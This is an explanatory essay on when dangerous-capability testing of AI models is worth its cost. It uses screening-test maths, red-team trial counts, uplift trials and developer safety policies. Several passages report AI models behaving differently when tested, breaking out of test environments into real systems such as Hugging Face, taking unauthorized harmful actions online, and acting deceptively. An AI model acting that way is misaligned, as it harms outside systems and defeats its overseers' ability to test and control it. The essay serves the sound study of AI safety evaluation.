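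Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with better elicitation, so a claim about what a model can do applies only to the set-up in which it was tested. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) cites a case in which Google's security researchers raised the score on a set of problems about a common type of software flaw from 2% to 71% by using a newer model and better tools. Some of that gain came from the newer model rather than from elicitation, but the example shows how misleading a low score can be.

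Models also fail tests for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions refusals, CAPTCHAs and broken infrastructure, which a person can fix by hand in a small test but not across hundreds of tasks. Developers also often give outside evaluators limited access, little information and little time. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access, ranging from querying the model to examining its internals, so that readers can tell how thorough a test could have been. An essay, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, points out that developers could also train a version of a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, then test that version. It found that only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and that there was limited evidence it had followed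 through.

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability and that most evaluations are biased towards underestimating the worst case.

The comparison with medicine also has limits. A screening programme tests a population and can measure how common the condition is, but a developer tests one model and so has to rely on judgement for the pre-test probability. The developer also has no more accurate method to check the evaluation against, whereas doctors can check an exercise test against an arteriogram. A negative result also goes out of date, perhaps within months, because the model's dangerous capabilities increase during training and again after release, when users connect it to new tools.

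Unlike a tumour being X-rayed, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use. Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem, because the same behaviour can affect every trial.

### How far estimates lag behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a mathematical model to show what happens when the danger keeps growing. They put danger on a single scale and assume that evaluators have tests for different points on it. A sensitivity function, *r*(*u*), gives the rate at which the tests detect danger at level *u*. An AI model fails every test above its true level *y*, so there are no false positives. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger, which makes it a lower bound on the truth. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level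 *x* is

P(estimate ≤ *x*) = exp(−the integral of *r*(*u*) from *x* to *y*)

If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the chance of noticing that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold *y*\* is

1 − exp(−*k* × (*y* − *y*\*))

An evaluation's sensitivity is its chance of catching an AI model that is past the threshold, and it is higher the further the model is past the threshold. In an example from Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Evaluators have an 86% chance of catching a model at level 6 if the detection rate is 2, and a 39% chance if it is 0.5. Just above the threshold, the chance is close to zero in both cases. Some diagnostic tests similarly miss more cases at an early stage of disease.

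Once danger is well above zero, the estimate is too low by about 1/*k* on average, which is half a unit at the higher rate and two units at the lower one. If danger rises by one unit per period, evaluators who detect the crossing do so an average of 0.5 periods late at the higher rate and 1.5 periods late at the lower one. At the lower rate, they also have an 8% chance of not having detected it by the time danger reaches the top of the scale.

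Those results depend on good tests at every level. If evaluators have few tests for severe dangers, and the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never noticing the crossing rises to about 10% for the better evaluators and 40% for the others. If they instead put all their effort into severe dangers, and the rate is 0.1 up to level 6 and high only above it, they typically notice the crossing about one period later than they would with good tests throughout. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

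Running the same tests again doesn't help in this model, because a test that missed a danger once will miss it every time. Only new tests, or old ones that the AI model has since become able to pass, add information. This assumption seems more realistic for AI evaluations than the one in most screening models, which is that errors are independent.

The detection rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real set of evaluations. The assumption of no false positives is also doubtful. If an AI model can pass a proxy task without being dangerous, the estimate is no longer a lower bound. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and also caution that a developer facing a deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false positive.

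### What a clean result proves

Developers often report that a model produced nothing harmful in a set of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research laboratory of the security firm APIsec, calculates how much such a result should reassure anyone. Suppose an unsafe model produces harmful output in a share *p* of trials and an acceptable model does so half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result in *n* trials is then

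((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

Kaur assumes that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. In the terms used for medical tests, B is 100 times H, and the treatment threshold is about 1%. If the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before the test, a clean result has to lower the odds that it is unsafe to 1 to 100 before release is the better choice. The second column of the table shows how many clean trials that takes. The other two columns use Kaur's formula with one assumption changed.

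| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean trials needed | If the pre-test probability is 10% | If acceptable models never cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 478 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 4,813 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 48,156 | 46,050 |

The harm rate matters far more than either assumption. Eight public test sets that Kaur examined have at most 2,100 prompts each. Some are large enough to find a harm that occurs in 1% of trials, but all are far too small to find one that occurs in 0.01%. A model with a harm rate of 0.01% would pass a test of 520 prompts 95% of the time. Such rare harms still matter because an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

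The calculation shows how to interpret a clean result, but not how often to expect one. Kaur defines an acceptable model under the 1% standard as one with a harm rate of 0.5%. Such a model would get through 915 trials without a harmful output only about 1% of the time, so a rule that required a clean result would hold back about 99 of every 100 acceptable models. A longer test that tolerated a few harmful outputs would hold back fewer of them. The problem disappears if acceptable models never cause harm, but that is a strict definition.

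The trials also have to be independent, but in practice many prompts are variations on a template. If the prompts come in groups of ten and the correlation within each group is 0.1, Kaur's correction nearly doubles the number required, from 915 to about 1,740. The prompts must also resemble what the model will face in use. In two widely used sets of harmful prompts, Kaur found that the prompts within a set were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. That comparison is weak evidence about whether the prompts resemble attackers' queries, which probably differ from ordinary users'.

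A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can need far fewer trials. Suppose a team of experts spends days trying to draw out a capability, and would succeed with 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones (Kaur's illustrative figures). Each failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, so three independent failures meet the standard that takes 915 simple prompts. If the team would also succeed with 85% of acceptable models, even five failures would only reduce the odds to about an eighth of their starting value. The prompts within one attempt don't count as separate trials, since each depends on the answers to earlier ones.

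To use this result, evaluators need to know how often their method succeeds on a model that has the capability. Kaur suggests testing the method on a reference model known to have the capability, as a laboratory runs a positive control. Developers often build suitable models but almost never publish the method's success rate on them. Without that rate, nobody can tell how strongly a failed attempt suggests that a model lacks the capability.

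### What a positive result is worth

According to Righetti, a model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. He describes how each success leads to a harder test. AI models did well on biology exams, so the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) commissioned questions that people couldn't answer with a web search. Models did as well as doctoral students on these. But answering questions is easier than fixing a failed experiment, fixing an expert's experiment is easier than teaching a beginner, and a beginner who can make a harmless virus may not be able to make a dangerous one. At every stage, sceptics can reasonably say that the test was too easy.

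Likelihood ratios show why both kinds of test are useful. In this invented example, the pre-test probability that a model is dangerous is 10%.

| | Written exam | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if the model is dangerous | 99% | 50% |
| Positive if it is not | 60% | 2% |
| Probability of danger after a positive | 15% | 74% |
| Probability of danger after a negative | 0.3% | 5% |

The exam is good at ruling out danger and the trial is good at confirming it. Which one a developer needs depends on the cost of the mitigation. If the mitigation costs little enough for Kaur's ratio of 100 to apply, a 15% chance of danger is far above the threshold for using it, and only a negative exam result would justify going without it. Stopping development costs much more. If B is only twice H, the threshold is 33%, and even a positive exam result can't justify a pause. Righetti is concerned with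 costly measures like this, which need harder tests to justify them.

One proposal is a randomized trial in which people without relevant training try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI help and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, about three months and a space like a garage laboratory, and would have to buy the equipment and learn the skills alone. Decision-makers would also agree in advance on what result would justify action.

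*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

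The AI group did somewhat better at individual steps. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis of all the tasks together. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

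AI models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests by then, so the trial suggests that a high score on such tests was weak evidence that a model could train a novice. But the trial was itself an insensitive test, so it doesn't prove that the scores were false positives. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Fewer people succeeded, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who had thought a tripling and no effect equally likely should lower the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22% after the negative result, assuming a false-positive rate of 5%. For a doubling, the probability would fall only to about 40%.

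The trial also left out some obstacles a terrorist would face. Participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project. But a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and might use AI more skilfully. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and newer models may give more help than those of mid-2025.

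### From a test result to expected deaths

To compare B with H, a decision-maker has to know how much harm a capability would cause. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates this for one threat, an individual or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate uses six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make the virus, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

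He then supposes that AI lets another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Without further mitigation, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median probabilities were 0.1% and 0.6%, and their expected deaths were 2,000 and 8,000.

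All of these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The 14,000 is a median, but a decision that minimizes expected loss should use the mean, which is higher because the range extends so far up. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the mean is about four times the median, and the additional deaths are about 50,000 a year rather than 12,000. Part of the estimated increase in deaths from AI help comes from an assumption that no evaluation of a model can check. Righetti assumes that, outside the small group with doctorates in laboratory biology, twice as large a share of the people able to make a virus would try to use it.

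Hong and colleagues' trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, gives some evidence on whether mid-2025 models had reached his laboratory threshold. By a standard calculation, its main result is consistent with anything from a 10-point fall in the success rate to a 7-point rise. A 10-point rise therefore looks unlikely, at least for the trial's tasks, which were probably easier than making influenza. But Righetti estimates that only about 1% of these graduates could make such a virus without AI. A one-point rise would double their number, and a trial of 153 people would almost certainly fail to detect it.

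The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a similar concern among experts, who said that variable biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to set a credible baseline. Righetti's calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. Someone who doubts the result can say whether they dispute how many people would try or how many would fail, and change that input.

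### Money and time

Simple prompts are cheap, but a full set of evaluations needs many of them. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, asked five times, which requires a million calls to the model. Tasks that take a model many steps can cost hundreds of dollars each. At $200 a trial, Kaur's 915 trials would cost $183,000, and the 92,097 trials would cost about $18.4 million.

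Pilditch, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, has written software that stops an evaluation once more trials would add little. The user sets how narrow the credible interval around the model's score must be. Pilditch tried stopping once the 97% interval was less than five percentage points wide in nine tests on existing benchmarks, each with about 2,000 planned trials. This rule would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the average score changed by less than one percentage point. Savings were largest for tests that gave a graded score instead of a pass or fail.

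Optimal stopping is less suited to the rare successes that matter most for dangerous capabilities. A model that fails the first few hundred trials will have a narrow interval close to zero, although it might succeed once in 10,000. Pilditch's software therefore requires an interval a fifth as wide when the success rate appears to be below 1%, but an interval one percentage point wide still can't distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.5%. None of the nine tests triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, though Pilditch examined it separately. Optimal stopping is therefore best used to save money on measuring common outcomes, so that evaluators can spend it on looking for rare ones.

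Trials with people are slower. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent about 23,000 hours in the laboratory. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers had released new models by then. Righetti's proposed trial would be more expensive, since with the same number of participants, the $50,000 allowances alone would come to $7.7 million. That is small next to a loss of $100 billion a year, so money is a weak reason not to run such a trial. The delay is harder to deal with. A developer can't easily postpone a release for most of a year, so the result may apply to a model that few people still use.

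### Accidents during testing

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out how much damage it could do. In a cyber evaluation, they then ask it to break into computers. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, the model may try to break into other people's computers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company had disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models running without cyber safeguards gained access to real computer systems. They could do so because an outside firm's test environment had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found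 no real-world harm from that incident. It also quotes Anthropic as blaming both poor operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

The damage here falls on outsiders, whereas the person injured by a medical test is usually the patient, who agreed to it and might have benefited. This damage belongs in T, and it probably grows with the capability being evaluated, since a model that is better at breaking into computers is also more likely to find a way out of the test. A developer who assumes that T is fixed will underestimate it for the most dangerous models.

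Accidents also interrupt testing. Reuters reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly stopped its own. It resumed the external tests after adding safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company paused some training, and that OpenAI had paused some work on its own models over safety concerns.

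The incidents did reveal how badly the models could behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of this. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems.

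## Is it worth testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities before mitigations exist?

Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities can be worthwhile before mitigations exist, because if the model turns out to be dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safe, the developer can decide not to release it. Wilson and Jungner's rule that a disease should have an accepted treatment before anyone screens for it would suggest waiting for mitigations, but doctors don't have this option. Whether early testing is worthwhile depends on what would be lost by withholding a dangerous model, how much harm that would prevent, and whether the developer would really do it.

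### Four possible responses to the same test

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. An evaluation costs 1 (in millions of dollars, say). It detects the capability 70% of the time if the model has it and gives a false alarm 10% of the time if the model doesn't. Releasing a capable model without protection causes a loss of 100. Withholding the model costs 15 and removes the loss. A mitigation, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, costs 2 and removes 90% of the loss. (All of these figures are invented.)

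The chance of a positive result is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.16. After a positive result, the probability that the model has the capability is 0.07/0.16, or 44%. After a negative result, it is 0.03/0.84, or 3.6%.

If the developer will release the model whatever the result, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 without the test and 11 with it, so the test has a net value of −1.

If withholding is the only possible response, a developer without a test should release the model, because the expected loss of 10 from release is smaller than the certain loss of 15 from withholding. With the test, the developer withholds the model after a positive result, for an average loss of 0.16 × 15 = 2.4. Dangerous models that the test misses add an average loss of 0.03 × 100 = 3, and the test itself adds 1. The total expected loss is 6.4, so the test has a net value of 10 − 6.4 = 3.6.

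Now suppose the mitigation is available only after a delay that costs 5, bringing the total cost of mitigation to 7. Without a test, the developer should delay and mitigate every model, because the cost plus the remaining loss is 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is less than 10. With the test, it delays and mitigates only after a positive result, at an expected cost of 0.16 × 7 = 1.12. Harm that gets past the mitigation adds 0.07 × 10 = 0.7, missed models add 3, and the test adds 1. The total is 5.8, so the test has a net value of 2.2.

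If the mitigation is ready now, using it on every model gives an expected loss of 2 + 1 = 3. The test can't reduce this, because even after a negative result, releasing the model unprotected has an expected loss of 3.6, compared with 2.4 with the mitigation. The developer mitigates whatever the result, so the net value of the test is again −1.

| Response available | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Net value of the test | Pre-test probabilities at which testing is worthwhile |
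|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (release regardless) | 10 | 11 | −1 | None |
| Withhold the model | 10 | 6.4 | +3.6 | 4.1% to 32% |
| Mitigate after a delay | 8 | 5.8 | +2.2 | 2.9% to 17% |
| Mitigate at once | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1.9% to 2.8% |

A test can be worth more before a cheap mitigation exists than after. The mitigation cuts the developer's expected loss from 6.4 to 3, and the developer no longer needs to know which models are dangerous. In medical terms, the pre-test probability of 10% is far above the test-treatment threshold of 2.8%, the point above which it is better to treat without testing.

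Here, testing first becomes worthwhile again once the mitigation costs more than 4.4, though that threshold depends on the other inputs. The test is worth most, about 3.9, when the mitigation costs 9, because a developer without a test is then indifferent between mitigating and releasing. Real mitigations can also require substantial resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. With overhead that high, a developer has reason to find out which models need full mitigation.

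The mitigation also has to work. If it removes only half of the loss, using it on every model costs 2 + 5 = 7. Testing and withholding the models that test positive is then better, because it still costs 6.4.

### Does withholding a model make it safe?

The example assumes that an unreleased model does no harm. But developers use unreleased models for their own research, and those models can cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping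 a model internal doesn't make it safe".

If a share *r* of the loss remains after the developer withholds a dangerous model, the net value of the test in the second row falls from 3.6 to 3.6 − 7*r*. The net value is 2.2 if a fifth of the loss remains and zero if just over half remains.

An evaluation shortly before release also comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of containment.

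Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less strict about internal use. It requires Google to assess a new model for critical capabilities before first deploying it externally. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google must adequately secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), but it must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level only before external deployment. This is reasonable if the danger comes from malicious customers, but it leaves a gap if the model itself might attack someone during a test, although Google has separate rules for models that could speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions.

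### When there are too few people to fix what the test finds

Zhang and Esposito (2026) derive a general version of these results in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a working paper from October. They model a firm that can't directly observe how reliable its AI agent is, so it pays people to review samples of the agent's work. Their data come from an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. The failures they measured were problems such as long pauses and sound that didn't match the picture, not dangerous capabilities, but the model doesn't depend on what the agent does.

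Zhang and Esposito's first proposition is that evaluation has no value unless repairs depend on what it finds. If the firm can't repair the agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation doesn't change how often the agent fails. This is the case in the value-of-information theorem where the same action is best whatever the result. They conclude that a firm can't judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

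They also show that more capacity for repairs can raise or lower the value of evaluation. Suppose an agent has two possible faults, and exactly one of them causes a loss of 10. Each fault is equally likely to be the harmful one, and each repair costs 1.

| Repairs the firm can make | Gain without evaluation | Gain with a perfect evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
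| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

A firm that can make both repairs will make both if it doesn't know which fault matters, so an evaluation only saves it the cost of the useless one. A firm that can make only one repair has to guess which fault matters unless it runs an evaluation. AI developers are probably closest to the firm that can make only one. A safety team that can build one new safeguard before the next release has a lot to gain from knowing whether the model is more dangerous in biology or in hacking.

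Zhang and Esposito couldn't test either result, because every part of the firm's service was evaluated. But the firm they describe seems to have found problems faster than it could fix them. Reviewers produced findings about every two weeks, while engineers updated the live version of the agent only three times in five months. After the April update, severe failures rose for several weeks before they began to fall. This record is only weak evidence that engineers were too busy, because a firm that deliberately saved its changes for a few large updates would have the same record.

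The paper also derives how often to test. Let *c* be the cost of an evaluation, *q* the variance that unrecorded changes add to the agent's reliability each week, and κ the weekly cost of each unit of variance in the firm's estimate. Testing every *h* weeks costs *c*/*h* a week. Uncertainty builds up between tests and costs an average of κ*qh*/2 a week. The total is lowest when

*h* = √(2*c* / (κ*q*))

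If the agent changes four times as fast, the firm should test twice as often. The firm's reviewers cost about $3,600 per fortnight. The estimated drift had a standard deviation of 0.086 a week on the paper's reliability scale, so *q* is 0.0074. If an error of 0.1 on that scale costs the firm $1,000 a week (an invented figure), κ is $100,000 and the best interval is about three weeks. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a test (95% range 1 to 21 weeks), the firm could no longer tell whether there had been a change as large as the one from its biggest update. They don't calculate a best interval because they don't know what errors cost the firm.

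This formula is a poor guide to testing for dangerous capabilities. It assumes that the agent is as likely to get better as worse and that errors in both directions are equally harmful. A model's dangerous capabilities mostly increase, and underestimating them is far more harmful than overestimating them. The formula also requires sampling error to be small compared with the drift between tests. Even the interviewing agent changed in a few large steps rather than gradually, so tests at fixed intervals could come just before a step. Zhang and Esposito suggest routinely testing after every planned update. For an AI model, that would mean testing after each stage of training and whenever users get new tools, with extra tests in between for unplanned changes.

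### Gaining time to build a mitigation

An early test can give a developer time to build a mitigation before release. Suppose building the mitigation in the example costs 3, in addition to the 2 for using it, and starting only at release causes the delay that costs 5. The developer has three sensible plans:

- Test at release and build the mitigation after a positive result, for an expected loss of 6.3.
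- Build the mitigation in advance without testing, for an expected loss of 6.
- Test early and start building after a positive result, for an expected loss of 5.5.

Early testing is the best plan here by a small margin. If building costs only 1, the developer should build in advance and skip the test, which lowers the expected loss to 4. One safeguard can also protect many later models, which lowers its cost per model. The case for early testing is therefore strongest for mitigations that are expensive to build and specific to one danger.

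An early test may also miss more, because a half-trained model might not yet have a capability that the finished one will have. In the example, building mitigations in advance becomes the better plan if the early test detects fewer than 64% of the models that will turn out to be dangerous.

Google tries to solve this problem with a safety buffer. Its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. It also defines alert thresholds, meant to warn Google if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan.

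The buffer has to cover the time between tests and the time needed to build a mitigation. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs four months to build the mitigation. A model may be just below the alert threshold at one test and cross it the next day, so the threshold has to be at least seven months of progress below the critical level. Faster progress requires a larger buffer, and Google says it may test more often or change the alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

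Google doesn't publish enough for outsiders to check the size of the buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' policies, scored Google 25% for explaining how its assessments allow for improvements made to a model after training. The review asked which improvements Google had considered and what forecasts it had made.

Google can also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. Some flexibility makes sense, but a company in a hurry to release a model could use the same rule to dismiss a real warning.

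A buffer also helps only if the developer uses the time. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies mitigations before models reach critical levels. According to its current framework, Google might not choose the specific mitigations until a model has reached the level, because it can't always predict which ones will be appropriate. If a mitigation takes months to build, choosing it that late wastes much of the buffer.

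### Promising to act before the result is known

A test is a waste of money if the developer will ignore the result, as in the first row of the example. A developer may well ignore it, since most of the harm would fall on other people. After a positive result, withholding the model costs the developer 15 and prevents an expected loss of 44, so withholding is in the developer's own interest only if the developer would bear at least 34% of that loss.

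Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, recommended in 2024 that developers make if-then commitments, which are promises to have certain mitigations in place if a model reaches a given capability, and to delay deployment or development if they aren't ready. A developer can make this promise before the mitigations exist and before it has a valuable model to lose. If people believe the promise, the test has value because a positive result will change what the developer does.

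*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains why the condition that triggers mitigations should be a capability. As long as a model can't do much harm, the developer can justify releasing it on that ground alone. Once the model passes the capability threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards work. Developers can use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out when they need to show this.

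*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organization METR, reports that 12 companies have published safety policies, most of which set capability thresholds. The promised responses are less definite. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a 2025 comparison, lists stronger safeguards as mandatory for Anthropic's models above a threshold, but says Anthropic "can" impose a delay. Google's response plan "may" include a pause if the mitigations seem insufficient. A test is more valuable when the response is mandatory, because outsiders can then predict what a positive result will lead to.

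### Measuring what a mitigation achieves

Testing a model before its mitigations exist also provides a baseline. In the example, the mitigation removes 90% of the loss, but a real developer can't know that figure without testing the model with and without the mitigation.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that test results from either before or after mitigation can mislead on their own. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be dangerous if someone steals it or finds a way around the refusals, while one that complies may be harmless because it knows too little to help. The paper recommends different actions for each combination of pre- and post-mitigation results.

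| | The model refuses dangerous requests | The model complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe to release, but future models need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe as an online service with restrictions, but not with public weights | Needs better safeguards before any release |

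In the top right cell, the developer learns that its safeguards are weak while the model is still too limited for this to matter. A safety buffer gives the same kind of early warning, but about the capability instead of the mitigation.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues applied this approach to four models. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o would have seemed about equally dangerous from the knowledge test alone, since both answered 70 to 75% of the questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%.

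The study only illustrates the method. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough that the models would answer them. They also chose their danger thresholds arbitrarily, and all four models are now old. They found that, at the time, OpenAI had reported results from before and after mitigation for o1, while Anthropic had reported only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5.

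### Arguments against testing early

One objection to testing is that a negative result creates false confidence, since evaluations easily miss a capability, as the last section described. In the example, someone who reads a negative result as proof of safety overlooks a remaining risk of 3.6%. But this does the most damage when a cheap mitigation already exists. If a developer who would have mitigated every model instead mitigates only those that test positive, the expected loss rises from 3 to 5. When no mitigation exists, the developer would have released the model anyway, so a negative result doesn't change the decision. If withholding the model is the only possible response to a positive result, the test is worth running as long as it detects at least 28% of dangerous models.

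The reply is weaker if a negative result leads the developer to stop working on mitigations. The developer can guard against this by publishing each negative result with the test's estimated detection rate and a date or event, such as further training, after which the result no longer counts.

Critics also point out that evaluators produce findings that nobody acts on. Zhang and Esposito's first proposition supports this point, and agreeing on a response is sometimes more useful than designing another test. But people outside the developer can act too. A government can restrict a model, and the owners of computer systems can fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A positive result can also help researchers develop a response. Early screening for type 1 diabetes, for example, supplied participants for a drug trial. Similarly, researchers building a safeguard against a capability need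 a model that has it.

Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities before mitigations exist isn't worth the money if nobody is likely to respond to a positive finding. This is the case when the developer won't withhold the model, won't tell anyone who could act and isn't working on a mitigation.

Publishing a finding could also tell rivals and attackers what is possible, much as public genetic test results can harm the people tested by informing insurers. In the example, the test is positive 16% of the time and has a net value of 3.6 when the developer can withhold the model. Publication would cancel that benefit only if each published positive raised the chance of a loss of 100 elsewhere by 22.5 percentage points. Another warning about a danger people already expect is unlikely to have so large an effect, but the first demonstration of a new way to cause harm might.

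Developers can reduce this risk by reporting in confidence. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government bodies detailed methods and results, while telling the public at least whether a model crossed a threshold set in advance. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the developer acted on what it found.

Finally, evaluations take time that could be spent on mitigations. Suppose a team can either run the test or use the same money to try to have the mitigation ready by release. Testing leaves an expected loss of 6.4 if withholding is the only response. Building leaves an expected loss of 4 if it succeeds and 11 if it fails, so it is the better choice if the chance of success is above 66%. This favors building first when engineers already know how to build the safeguard, but not when nobody knows how to protect against the danger. The two kinds of work also overlap, because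 the team that builds a mitigation has to test whether it works.

### What developers have done

Developers have sometimes added protections without waiting for a clear positive result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI did the same for biological risks with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and for hacking risks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

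These decisions resemble the last row of the example. A mitigation that costs 2 and prevents a loss of 90 is worth using if the probability of the capability is above 2.2%, and a developer who can't rule out the capability presumably thinks it is more likely than that. More testing would have delayed the release without changing the safeguards. The tests were still useful because negative results had let the companies release earlier models without the extra safeguards, which can block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers.

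OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already delayed the model to strengthen its safeguards. Стандарт reports that OpenAI then released Astra to a limited number of organizations before paying subscribers, and that the public version refuses advanced tasks such as writing working exploits. Vetted security professionals are to get fewer restrictions through OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

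This is mitigation after a delay, and the restrictions also lower H. They mostly affect people who want to write exploits, whereas a total ban on the model would have taken a useful tool away from everyone. OpenAI has continued to develop the restricted capability and announced a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page.

OpenAI went further and reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a *New York Times* report that the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour. In November OpenAI said it was "holding back"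 the model because it needed more time, so the cancellation may turn out to be a delay.

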